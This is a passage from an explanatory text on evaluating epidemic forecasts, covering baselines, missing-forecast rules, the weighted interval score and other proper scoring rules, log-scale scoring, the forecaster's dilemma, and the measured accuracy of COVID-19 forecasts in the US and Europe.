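Suppose the hospital from the earlier example had 16, 19, 18, 23, 29 and 36 influenza admissions in the last six weeks. The weekly changes are +3, −1, +5, +6 and +7. Including each change with its sign reversed gives ten values centred on zero, so the baseline predicts neither a rise nor a fall. Eight of the ten lie between −6 and +6, so the forecast for next week has a median of 36 and an 80 percent interval from 30 to 42. A real baseline needs a longer history than this to give a believable 95 percent interval.

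For longer horizons, the modeller can add up one randomly drawn change for each week ahead. If the changes are independent, the four-week interval is twice as wide as the one-week interval. The German and Polish baseline instead used intervals of the same width at every horizon, estimated from the last five observations. Its 95 percent intervals for German deaths contained nine of ten outcomes one week ahead but only five of nine two weeks ahead, partly because deaths were rising steadily. A model can beat a baseline more easily when the baseline's intervals are too narrow.

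The persistence baseline is hard to beat when an epidemic is flat and easy to beat when it grows or shrinks steadily. Reporting faults can also make it easier to beat. If a state that normally reports 100 deaths a week adds a backlog of 400, the baseline forecasts 500 for the following week and has a large error if reports return to 100. Every model that left the backlog out of its forecast then looks better by comparison. Cramer and colleagues found that the US baseline's largest errors tended to follow outliers like this, while most other models were robust to them.

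Researchers do not agree on one baseline. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the last known value as its baseline forecast, while *EpiFlow* (2026) uses ARIMA, a statistical model that predicts a series from its own past. *Mind the Baseline* compares ten kinds of baseline on data from the COVID-19 and influenza hubs and concludes that the choice greatly affects the evaluation. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that a model beat the baseline unless they know which baseline was used.

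### Choosing the truth and handling missing forecasts

Organisers also have to say in advance which data they will treat as the truth. Bracher and colleagues named data from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) as their main source. They repeated every evaluation with Johns Hopkins data, and the overall results held. A named source can stop publishing, as the ECDC did with its daily figures on 14 December 2020, five days before the study ended, so the team took the last week's data from the national authorities.

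A forecast's score also depends on which version of the data it is checked against, because counts can be revised. Cramer and colleagues scored US death forecasts against the data as they stood on 16 November 2021, leaving out anything first published in the previous two weeks because it might still change. They also excluded 11 weekly counts that changes in reporting had made negative. Backlogs are harder to handle, because a forecast that was right about the people dying in a given week will score badly if the state adds 400 older deaths to that week's report. Dropping such weeks is reasonable, but an evaluator who decides this after seeing the scores could also drop a model's worst failures. Cramer and colleagues ran their evaluation with and without individual outliers, and the rankings barely changed.

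Teams miss weeks for innocent reasons, such as a computer failure, but a team could also skip weeks that look hard to forecast. Bracher and colleagues gave each missing forecast the worst score that any other team received for the same target and week, and reported no average for teams that missed more than a third of their forecasts. Cramer and colleagues instead required usable forecasts in at least 47 of 79 weeks, each covering at least 25 of 51 places and all four horizons, and 28 models qualified. Since a team could still skip 32 weeks, they also adjusted the scores by pairwise comparison.

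In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator takes two models at a time and uses only the forecasts that both of them made. The score is the weighted interval score (WIS), as in the test of GISST. For models i and j, as *EpiFlow* sets out,

θᵢⱼ = (average WIS of model i) / (average WIS of model j)

With M models in all, the relative skill of model i is the geometric mean of its ratios:

θᵢ = (θᵢ₁ × θᵢ₂ × … × θᵢₘ)^(1/M)

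Dividing θᵢ by the baseline's value gives the relative WIS, so the baseline always has a relative WIS of 1.

Suppose a season has as many easy weeks as hard ones. The baseline scores 10 in easy weeks and 40 in hard ones, and model A scores 8 and 32. Model C forecasts only the easy weeks and scores 9. C looks best on plain averages, with 9 compared with 20 for A and 25 for the baseline. When each pair is compared only on the weeks both forecast, A's score is 0.8 times the baseline's, and C's is 0.9 times the baseline's and 1.125 times A's. The relative WIS is therefore 0.8 for A and 0.9 for C, so A is the better model.

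The method adjusts for how hard the forecast weeks were for everyone, but it cannot show how C would have done in the weeks it skipped. If C is especially bad in hard weeks, its score of 0.9 overstates its accuracy. Evaluators therefore still need a rule about how many weeks a team may miss.

Averages can mislead even when no forecasts are missing. National counts are so large that they dominate an average that also includes the states, while territories with almost no deaths improve the average score of any model that includes them. Cramer and colleagues therefore averaged over the 50 states only. They also reported results by horizon and for four phases of the pandemic, so a reader can see whether a good average comes from one easy period. Scoring only the weeks that turned out to be dramatic can also mislead, because it can reward a model that always predicts dramatic changes.

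### The German and Polish study of 2020

Bracher and colleagues followed most of this procedure in a ten-week study with thirteen teams, which makes it a useful example. They deposited the protocol in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. The protocol fixed the targets (weekly cases and deaths in each country), the horizons, the end date of 19 December, the scores, the main source of truth, the rule for missing forecasts and the persistence baseline. It also named the median of the teams' forecasts as the main ensemble, which stopped the organisers from choosing the best of several ensembles later.

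The organisers disclosed that they added two more baselines after the protocol. One extends the growth rate between the last two weeks, so a rise from 100 to 120 gives a forecast of 144. The other is exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method that gives recent weeks more weight. The table shows the average WIS of all three baselines and the ensemble, where lower scores are better.

| Target | Horizon | Persistence | Extrapolation | Exponential smoothing | Median ensemble |
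|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 1 week | 12,998 | 10,522 | 11,014 | 8,094 |
| Cases, Germany | 2 weeks | 25,543 | 26,195 | 28,625 | 25,017 |
| Cases, Poland | 1 week | 18,119 | 11,917 | 14,100 | 8,862 |
| Cases, Poland | 2 weeks | 35,107 | 34,212 | 37,980 | 24,620 |
| Deaths, Germany | 1 week | 263 | 134 | 190 | 135 |
| Deaths, Germany | 2 weeks | 510 | 246 | 415 | 216 |
| Deaths, Poland | 1 week | 275 | 286 | 339 | 148 |
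| Deaths, Poland | 2 weeks | 529 | 702 | 856 | 289 |

For German deaths one week ahead, the ensemble's score was about half that of the persistence baseline (lower is better), but extrapolation did just as well because German deaths rose steadily for most of the study. In Poland, extrapolation did worse than persistence on deaths. The hardest baseline to beat varied, which is a good reason to report more than one.

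The ensemble and several teams beat the persistence baseline, which always forecasts a plateau, on deaths up to three or four weeks ahead. Deaths follow infections by weeks, so many of the deaths being forecast come from infections that have already happened. On cases, almost no model did meaningfully better than persistence beyond one or two weeks. German cases levelled off in November after new restrictions and a change in testing, but many models forecast continued growth. Germany had a plateau for about half of the study, which favoured the persistence baseline.

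Most teams' intervals were too narrow. The ensemble's 95 percent intervals for cases two weeks ahead contained seven of nine outcomes in Germany and six of nine in Poland. Some teams beat the ensemble on particular targets. For German cases one week ahead, Epi1Ger, an extended SEIR model, scored 5,709 against the ensemble's 8,094 (lower is better). But with only ten weekly outcomes and more than a dozen entries, some model was likely to look excellent by luck, and nobody could have known in October which one it would be.

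Bracher and colleagues thought case forecasts three and four weeks ahead were of limited use. The US hub had set those horizons for deaths, and the German and Polish hub extended them to cases in the summer, when there were few infections and restrictions hardly changed. By autumn, case numbers more than twelve days ahead depended too much on measures that governments had not yet announced. Most models assumed no change in policy, so their output was closer to a projection under constant restrictions than to a forecast. The organisers removed the longer-range forecasts from the default view of their website but kept collecting them, and published the results in a supplement as the protocol required.

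### Correcting recent counts with a nowcast

Every forecast starts from the latest counts, and those are usually too low. If admissions rise from 100 to 110 but only 86 percent of last week's admissions have been reported so far, the recorded count falls to 95. A model fitted to the 95 will estimate β too low and carry that error into the forecast.

The simplest nowcast divides the count so far by the share that had arrived after the same delay in the past. For the hospital with 31 recorded admissions, that gives 31/0.86, or about 36. To do this for many days at once, a statistician makes a table with a row for each day and a column for each length of delay. The rows for recent days are incomplete, so the statistician uses the older rows to estimate how much to add. The range around the nowcast can come from a probability model of the delays, or from how far earlier nowcasts were from the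 final numbers.

*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) tested eight nowcasting methods on a count that took unusually long to become complete. From November 2021, Germany tied its restrictions to the number of people hospitalized with COVID-19 per 100,000, counting each patient on the date a health office registered the positive test. A patient whose test was registered on 1 December and who entered hospital on 12 December counted towards 1 December. The first published value for a day was only 50 to 60 percent of the eventual total, and the value two weeks later was about 85 percent. The thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 for restrictions applied to the first value. That value was over 75 percent of the total in Bremen but under half in Saxony, so states with the same published number could have quite different burdens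 on their hospitals.

Each day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, the teams estimated the final value for that day and the previous 28. Most methods removed about 80 percent of the error in the uncorrected numbers, and the best removed about 90 percent. A large improvement was expected because the uncorrected numbers were known to be far too low. The average of all the teams' nowcasts was the most accurate for the latest few days, which matter most to a forecaster.

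Nearly all the nowcasts' intervals were too narrow. Most teams ignored reports that came more than about 40 days late, although more than 3 percent of hospitalizations were reported after more than 70 days. The best-calibrated methods based their intervals on the errors of past nowcasts. Sudden changes in reporting caused the worst misses. When hospitals in Saxony were overwhelmed in November 2021, reports slowed and the nowcasts were too low.

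The project also shows that the ranking of methods can depend on which count is treated as the truth. The protocol defined the final value as the number on record on 8 August 2022, so late reports had 259 days to arrive for the first day of the study but only 100 for the last. Wolffram and colleagues then rescored the methods against a total that counted only reports up to 40 days late. The combined nowcast scored best, and the method that had originally scored best overall, run with a similar 42-day limit, was no longer clearly better than the others. The team now thinks the 40-day cutoff might have been the better choice.

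### What EPIFORGE requires of a published forecast

Readers can judge a test only if the paper describes it. In *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) set out EPIFORGE 2020, a 19-item checklist for reporting such research. They surveyed 46 modellers and users of models in three rounds, kept items rated at least 8 out of 10 for importance on average, and settled the doubtful ones at a meeting in January 2020.

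Under the checklist, authors should state the targets and horizons and justify the horizon length. They should say whether they made the forecasts in real time or afterwards, describe how they processed the data, including outliers, and share data and code or explain why they can't. They should explain how they validated the model, including how many versions they considered, which helps readers spot tuning on the test period. Where possible, they should compare the model with a benchmark and justify their choice of benchmark. Other items cover uncertainty, weaknesses, a plain-language summary and time-stamped results.

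EPIFORGE is a reporting standard, and Pollett and colleagues say it does not tell scientists how to forecast. A paper can use a weak baseline and still satisfy every item, as long as it explains the choice. None of the 19 items explicitly requires authors to say which version of the data a retrospective forecast used or how they scored missing forecasts, so readers have to check for both.

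## Scoring a forecast against the outcome

Most epidemic forecasters now score forecasts against outcomes with the weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* describes as the de facto standard. It takes longer to explain than an average error or a hit rate, but those simpler measures, used alone, can make a bad forecast look good.

### Errors of the middle estimate

The absolute error is the distance between the forecast's median and the outcome. If a hospital's forecast has a median of 60 admissions and 72 patients are admitted, the absolute error is 12. The absolute percentage error divides this by the outcome, which gives 17 percent, so that small hospitals can be compared with large ones. The squared error gives more weight to large misses.

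The best single number to report depends on the error measure. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, explain that a forecaster minimises the expected absolute error by reporting the median and the expected squared error by reporting the mean. The percentage error favours low forecasts, because underprediction can never produce an error above 100 percent, while overprediction has no limit. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 50, 100 and 150 admissions are equally likely. Reporting 100, which is both the median and the mean, gives an average percentage error of 44 percent, while reporting 50 gives 39 percent. The forecaster therefore scores better by reporting the lowest of the three numbers, which would be a poor basis for hospital planning.

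Other popular measures can also be misleading. Held and Meyer note that forecasts exactly twice as high as the outcomes correlate perfectly with them. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* points out that a forecaster can get a high R², the share of variation explained, by repeating the latest value.

None of these measures assesses a forecast's stated range. In Held and Meyer's test on influenza-like illness in Switzerland, one method had the lowest root mean squared error of five for forecasts up to 30 weeks ahead, but by far the worst result on a score that accounts for uncertainty, because its ranges were excessively wide. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) found the same mismatch among 22 models that forecast deaths four weeks ahead. Models with accurate middle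 estimates did not necessarily have good uncertainty estimates, or vice versa.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside an interval, so a 95 percent interval should contain about 95 percent of outcomes. Calibration means more broadly that stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level. To check it, an evaluator can record where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of the outcomes land in each tenth of the distribution. If too many land in the lowest and highest tenths, the forecasts were too narrow, and if too many land in the middle, they were too wide.

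Coverage is a noisy measure over a single season. Even if the weeks are independent, perfectly calibrated 95 percent intervals have about an 8 percent chance of missing three or more outcomes in 20 weeks. In an epidemic the misses tend to cluster, because a forecaster who overlooks a new variant one week will often be wrong the next week too.

A forecaster can also get good coverage without any skill. Giving a range of zero to a million admissions in 19 weeks and an impossible range in the twentieth would produce exactly 95 percent coverage. A more realistic example is a forecast taken from the same week in earlier years. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distribution and doesn't depend on the outcome, so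 a forecast of 59 to 61 admissions is very sharp even if 200 patients arrive. In Gneiting and Raftery's view, forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

Judging forecasts by coverage alone can favor the worse model. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares one-week-ahead forecasts from two models in the 2016–17 FluSight challenge. The 80 percent intervals of SARIMA, a seasonal time-series model, contained 88 percent of outcomes, while those of KCDE, which builds its forecast from similar past situations, contained all of them. SARIMA's coverage was closer to the target, but KCDE had the better average weighted interval score (WIS), 0.25 percentage points against 0.35 (lower is better). The two models' intervals were about equally wide, but KCDE's were better placed.

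### Proper scoring rules

A single score has to combine calibration and sharpness without tempting forecasters to misstate what they believe. A scoring rule that meets this condition is called proper. Let S(F, G) be the average penalty for stating the distribution F when the outcomes actually follow G. The rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G

so that a forecaster who believes G can do no better on average than to state G. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse.

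The Brier score, which a meteorologist introduced in 1950, applies to events that either happen or don't. The penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 percent chance that admissions will rise next week. Stating 70 percent gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, while stating 50 percent gives 0.25 and stating 100 percent gives 0.30. The average penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the probability they believe.

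If the penalty is |p − y| instead of its square, a forecaster can score better by exaggerating their confidence. When an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent gets an average penalty of 0.42, but a forecast of 100 percent gets only 0.30. Held and Meyer advise against using this score for that reason.

Public health agencies have used improper scores too. Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight scored teams by the logarithm of the total probability they had placed on the observed category and its near neighbours, because the organisers wanted to credit forecasts that were close enough for practical purposes. This rule rewarded overconfidence, whether or not any team took advantage of it. For example, a team might think three adjacent categories are equally likely, under a rule that counts one neighbour on each side. If the team reports those probabilities, it gets full marks only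 when the middle category occurs. If it puts all its probability on the middle category, it gets full marks whichever of the three occurs.

### The interval score and the WIS

The interval score applies to a single prediction interval. If the interval runs from l to u and should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the score is

IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

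The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty of 2/α for each admission by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. The penalty is 40 points per admission for a 95 percent interval, where α is 0.05, and 4 points for a 50 percent interval, where α is 0.5.

These multipliers make the score proper. Raising the upper limit of a 95 percent interval by one admission always adds 1 penalty point, and it removes 40 whenever the outcome lies above the limit. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of exceeding it is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, which is the chance that a 95 percent interval should leave above its upper limit.

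The WIS combines the median, m, with K intervals at different levels:

WIS = [½|y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS(α₁) + … + (αₖ/2) × IS(αₖ)] / (K + ½)

Here αₖ belongs to the last of the K intervals. In the COVID-19 hubs, K is 11 and the widest interval is 98 percent. With no intervals, the WIS is the absolute error of the median. The WIS always has the same unit as the target, such as admissions or deaths.

Suppose a hospital compares a model with a persistence baseline over two weeks, using two prediction intervals (K = 2). Each gives the same forecast in both weeks. The model has a median of 100, a 50 percent interval from 80 to 125 and a 95 percent interval from 50 to 200. The baseline has a median of 90, a 50 percent interval from 60 to 120 and a 95 percent interval from 0 to 230. The hospital admits 110 patients in the first week and 220 in the second, during a surge. The interval scores have weights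 of 0.25 for the 50 percent interval and 0.025 for the 95 percent interval.

| Part of the score | Model, 110 admitted | Baseline, 110 admitted | Model, 220 admitted | Baseline, 220 admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the error of the median | 5 | 10 | 60 | 65 |
| 0.25 × score of the 50 percent interval | 11.25 | 15 | 106.25 | 115 |
| 0.025 × score of the 95 percent interval | 3.75 | 5.75 | 23.75 | 5.75 |
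| Sum | 20 | 30.75 | 190 | 185.75 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 8 | 12.3 | 76 | 74.3 |

In the quiet week, the model's score is 35 percent lower than the baseline's. In the surge week, the model's median and 50 percent interval are closer to the outcome than the baseline's, but it scores slightly worse because the outcome, 220, lies outside its 95 percent interval. The average score over both weeks is 42 for the model and 43.3 for the baseline, so the model's relative WIS is 0.97.

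The surge week accounts for 76 of the model's 84 points, so it nearly cancels the model's large advantage from the quiet week. With ten such quiet weeks and one surge, the relative WIS would be 0.79, and the surge would still account for about half of the model's total. A slightly wider forecast would also have lowered the model's relative WIS. If the upper limit of its 95 percent interval had been 230 instead of 200, its score would have risen by 0.3 in the quiet week and fallen by 7.7 in the surge, and its relative WIS would have been 0.88.

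An evaluator should also show scores by week, because the average of 0.97 doesn't show that the model was much better in one week and slightly worse in the other. It also helps to split the WIS into parts for interval width, underprediction and overprediction. Of the model's 76 points in the surge week, 6 came from width and 70 from underprediction. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* makes a similar split for outbreaks in five cities. There, the models that assumed continued or only slowly weakening growth overpredicted, mostly before the peak.

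Colonna and colleagues object that interval scores have no direct intuitive meaning, and a weighted interval score (WIS) of 8 is indeed neither good nor bad until it is compared with the score of another forecast of the same outcome. They prefer to multiply a measure of sharpness by a p-value for calibration, so that a sharp forecast cannot make up for poor calibration. The WIS does allow that trade, and evaluators usually report coverage beside it. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, for example, gives the WIS, the mean absolute error and the coverage of the 50 and 95 percent intervals. Its relative WIS compares each forecast with an existing ensemble instead of a persistence baseline, so a value of 1 is harder to reach than in most studies.

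Dividing by another forecast's score can also, in theory, reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery show that scores measured against a reference forecast are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For one such score, based on the Brier score, the gain from dishonesty becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, and most evaluators treat the problem as harmless.

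A relative WIS of 0.97 may also be due to chance, especially with only two weeks of data. The usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two models' scores by its standard error and allows for correlation between nearby weeks. According to Bracher and colleagues, no version of the test is widely accepted for forecasts of many places at once. States in the same wave are not independent, so a researcher who treats fifty of them as fifty separate tests will find significant differences too often.

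### The continuous ranked probability score and the logarithmic score

The WIS approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which uses the whole forecast distribution. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for values of x below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. At any one value of x, the squared term is the Brier score for the event that the outcome is x or less. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all values of x. As the number of evenly spaced intervals grows, the WIS approaches the CRPS. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 models from the 2016–17 FluSight challenge, the WIS with eleven intervals agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS.

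The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Some authors leave out the minus sign, so that higher is better. The score is strictly proper, but unlike the WIS and the CRPS, it does not depend on how far from the outcome the forecast placed the rest of its probability.

The logarithmic score and the WIS can therefore rank forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast F, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and a forecast G, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the outcome is 190, both forecasts are far too low. F has the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gave 190 a probability of 0.009 percent, against 0.006 percent for G. G has the better WIS, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) put at 88.9 for G and 105.3 for F in a *Correction*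 to the paper. A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds using G and 118 using F. Neither is close to 190, but ten more beds are useful, and this is a good argument for the WIS when people will act on the forecast.

The logarithmic score is better at detecting overconfidence than the WIS or the CRPS. Two FluSight entries had accurate central estimates but gave extreme outcomes too little probability, so they did fairly well on the WIS and the CRPS and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. An agency may prefer the logarithmic score if a single very large forecast error would do serious harm. However, the score becomes infinite if even one observed outcome had a forecast probability of zero. FluSight used to cap the penalty at 10, which made the score improper.

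Hubs that collect quantiles can't use the logarithmic score, because when an outcome falls outside the widest interval, the score depends on probabilities that the team never stated. With a 98 percent interval and more than 50 states and territories, that happens about once a week even for a perfectly calibrated model.

In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so evaluators should choose the score with its use in mind. In *When are predictions useful?*, Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024) build a threshold for practical usefulness into an interval score.

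### Why scores grow with case numbers

A forecaster who knows the exact distribution of the outcome still gets a higher average CRPS when epidemic counts are larger, because larger counts vary more. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that this forecaster's average CRPS is roughly the standard deviation divided by √π. If the variance is μ + μ²/10, where μ is the mean, the standard deviation is about 33 at a mean of 100 and about 318 at a mean of 1,000. The average CRPS then rises from about 19 to about 179, although the forecasts are equally good.

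Average weighted interval scores (WIS) depend mostly on large places and on weeks near a peak. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* divided the WIS by population to remove the effect of a region's size, but the score for influenza admissions still rose until the peak in late December and then fell.

Scores from different seasons are just as hard to compare. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports a total WIS of 197,834 for the FluSight ensemble in 2023–24 and 554,066 in 2024–25. A bigger flu season probably explains much of the increase. But the ensemble fell from 8th of 32 forecasts to 20th of 42, and the coverage of its 90 percent intervals dropped from 86 to 76 percent, so the forecasts probably got worse as well.

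Bracher and colleagues defend giving more weight to large numbers when scoring forecasts, since forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a more serious mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse and colleagues reply that the average score then gives little weight to the start of a wave, when numbers are small but a warning is most useful.

### Scoring on the log scale

To score on the log scale, the evaluator takes the logarithm of every forecast quantile and outcome, then calculates the WIS as usual. The score then measures relative error. If every number in the hospital example were ten times as large, the model's WIS for the quiet week would be 80 instead of 8, but its log-scale WIS would stay at about 0.08.

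The log scale also measures errors in the growth rate. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a day and admissions grow by 5 percent a day, compounded continuously, so that they reach 201 a day after 14 days. A forecast based on 2 percent growth gives 132, and one based on 8 percent gives 306. Both growth rates are wrong by 3 percentage points, but the absolute errors are 69 and 105, so the natural scale penalises the higher forecast more. On the log scale, both errors are 14 × 0.03, or 0.42.

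Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models that forecast cases and deaths in 32 European countries between March 2021 and December 2022. On the natural scale, the worst scores tended to come just after a peak, when the forecasts were still rising but cases were already falling. The log scale gave more weight to missing the start of an upswing. Switching to it changed the rankings noticeably, although the hub's ensemble stayed in first place. For cases, one model that often overshot moved up and the baseline moved down.

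Rankings don't always change much between the natural and log scales. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* gives the relative WIS on both. The six entries that beat the baseline on the natural scale in 2021–22 also beat it on the log scale, in the same order. The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.82 on the natural scale and 0.83 on the log.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so evaluators usually add a small number, often 1, to every value first. In the hospital example, this gives the model a relative WIS of 0.79, compared with 0.97 on the natural scale, and the model now scores better than the baseline in the surge week as well. Its 95 percent interval still misses the surge, but 220 is only slightly above 200 in relative terms, so the miss no longer outweighs its better median and 50 percent interval. The log scale also penalizes the baseline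 in both weeks for a 95 percent interval that starts at zero, because a range from 0 to 230 is very wide in relative terms. If the evaluator adds 10 instead of 1, the relative WIS is 0.84. Bosse and colleagues found that a very small added number could give the smallest countries the most weight in the average, and they suggest checking the effect of different choices on a graph.

The surge week still accounts for 86 percent of the model's total on the log scale, because the outcome was more than twice the median forecast, a large error even in relative terms. Taking logarithms keeps large places and large waves from dominating an average, but one very bad forecast can still make up most of a model's total.

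If an evaluator calculates the WIS first and then takes its logarithm, the score is no longer proper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, forecasters scored best under a similar rule when they understated the true spread by 10 percent.

The square root is a milder alternative to the logarithm. *Networked SIRS model with Kalman filter state estimation for epidemic monitoring* uses it to balance large and small countries. It suits counts whose variance is proportional to their mean. In the European data, the spread grew almost in proportion to the mean, so the logarithm evened out the scores better. An agency that needs enough beds at the peak should give more weight to the natural scale, and one that wants early warning should give more weight to the log scale. Both scores are easy to report.

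### Why scoring only the surges backfires

Health officials care most about surges, but scoring models only on surges favours a model that always predicts one, because its false alarms in quiet weeks are not counted.

Suppose admissions surge in one week out of ten and nobody can predict which. An honest forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of a surge every week, and an alarmist gives 100 percent. Over all ten weeks, the honest forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09 and the alarmist has 0.90. If the evaluator scores only the surge week, the honest forecaster gets 0.81 and the alarmist gets a perfect 0.

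Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that scoring forecasts only on the highest outcomes can make a worse forecaster look better. They simulated 10,000 outcomes that were partly predictable. One forecaster had all the information that could help. Another, the "extremist", had the same information but always added 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome to the forecast. Over all the outcomes, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the informed forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the highest 5 percent, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16. The ranking also reversed under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

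This happens because the highest outcomes are mostly cases where chance pushed the result above what anyone could have foreseen. When the simulated outcome was 2, the informed forecaster's estimate averaged only about 0.67. The forecasts were unbiased, since the average outcome after any given forecast equaled that forecast. Selecting cases by their outcome created the apparent bias. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket item that nobody buys on a particular day. Any sales forecast above zero for that day was too high, however good the forecasting method.

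Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes is most misleading when outcomes are hard to predict. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, a forecaster with good enough information scored best even on the extreme cases. Scoring only surges is therefore probably more misleading for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead.

Lerch and colleagues also found the effect in forecasts of US economic growth. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a model with time-varying parameters had a better CRPS over all quarters than a constant-parameter model. When they scored only the quarters with very low growth, the constant-parameter model did slightly better.

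Giving surges extra weight has the same flaw if the weight depends on the outcome. *Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions* (2026) weights each error by how much cases actually rose that week. Emphasizing growth is sensible because growing outbreaks need the fastest response. But weeks without growth get no weight, so a model that predicts growth every week isn't penalized for its false alarms. Such a measure can describe forecast errors during growth, but it shouldn't be used to choose the best model.

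Removing forecasts because they were badly wrong is a similar mistake. Bosse and colleagues dropped a few extremely inaccurate forecasts to make the effect of the log scale easier to see, but they warn against doing this in an ordinary evaluation.

It is better to group the weeks by forecast probability. For example, an evaluator can take all the weeks in which a model gave at least a 30 percent chance that admissions would double, and count how often they did. This shows whether the model's warnings are reliable. If admissions doubled in far fewer than 30 percent of those weeks, the model overstated the risk.

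An evaluator can also apply the Brier score, in every week, to an event that matters, such as admissions above 150. The threshold-weighted CRPS extends this idea to a range of thresholds:

twCRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The weight w(x) depends on the threshold x and not on the outcome y, so the score remains proper. With a weight of 1 above 150 admissions and 0 below, the score does not measure how well the model distinguishes 50 admissions from 90. Quiet weeks are still scored, however, so a forecaster who always predicts more than 150 admissions scores badly in those weeks. When Lerch and colleagues applied such a score to their simulation, the informed forecaster averaged 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

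But the threshold shouldn't be too high. If no outcome in the test exceeds it, the forecaster who gave extreme outcomes the least probability gets the best score, even if that forecaster dangerously underestimated the risk. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts. An evaluator with one or two winters of data should therefore rank models by the ordinary score over all weeks and use the weighted score as a supplement.

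## How accurate COVID-19 forecasts were one to four weeks ahead

The best evidence on how accurate COVID-19 forecasts were comes from 2020 to early 2022, when dozens of teams submitted forecasts every week. Two large evaluations cover the United States, one for deaths and one for cases. A third covers both deaths and cases in 32 European countries, and a group at Imperial College London assessed its own forecasts of deaths in 81 countries. COVID-19 was probably harder to forecast then than it is now, because the virus was new, governments kept changing their restrictions, and the Delta and Omicron variants arrived within a year of each other.

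None of these evaluations scored forecasts of hospital admissions, which matter most to a hospital. CDC now uses an ensemble to forecast the hospital burden of COVID-19 for the current week and the next three, according to its *Behind the Model*.

### Deaths in the United States

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the 50 states, Washington D.C., three territories and the United States as a whole. The forecasts covered 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, a period that included the large winter surge of 2020–21 and the Delta wave.

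The hub's ensemble, which for most of that time was the median of all the teams' forecasts, ranked first with a relative WIS of 0.61. Its error was 39 percent lower than that of the persistence baseline, which assumes that next week will look like the last. Of the 28 models, one was the baseline itself, 18 beat it and nine did not. The ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained 90 percent of outcomes, so outcomes fell outside them about twice as often as they should have. Only two other models reached 90 percent coverage.

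Averaged over all teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Error grew faster for the baseline, which simply repeats the last number. Its average WIS rose from 35.8 to 70.1, while the lowest average of any model rose from 24.9 to 39.9. Eleven models beat the baseline at one week and nineteen did at four. Models were therefore most useful relative to the baseline at the longer horizons, even though their own errors were largest there. Next week's deaths usually resemble this week's, so models can improve little on the baseline one week ahead.

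The ensemble was also the most consistent model. It was the only one to beat the baseline in every place, and its four-week-ahead forecasts beat the baseline in every week. It ranked in the top half of the models for more than three quarters of the outcomes it forecast, though it had the best forecast less often than any other model. Its advantage varied by place, with a relative WIS of 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana but 0.9 in Vermont, where there were few deaths to forecast.

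The ensemble's four-week forecasts did worst in early December 2020, when their average WIS was 111.7 and 15 of 26 other models beat them. In states with severe waves, Cramer and colleagues found that forecasts were too low as a wave grew and too high as it declined. In the waves they examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained fewer than 80 percent of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95 percent, but only because they were very wide.

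### What separated the good compartmental models from the bad

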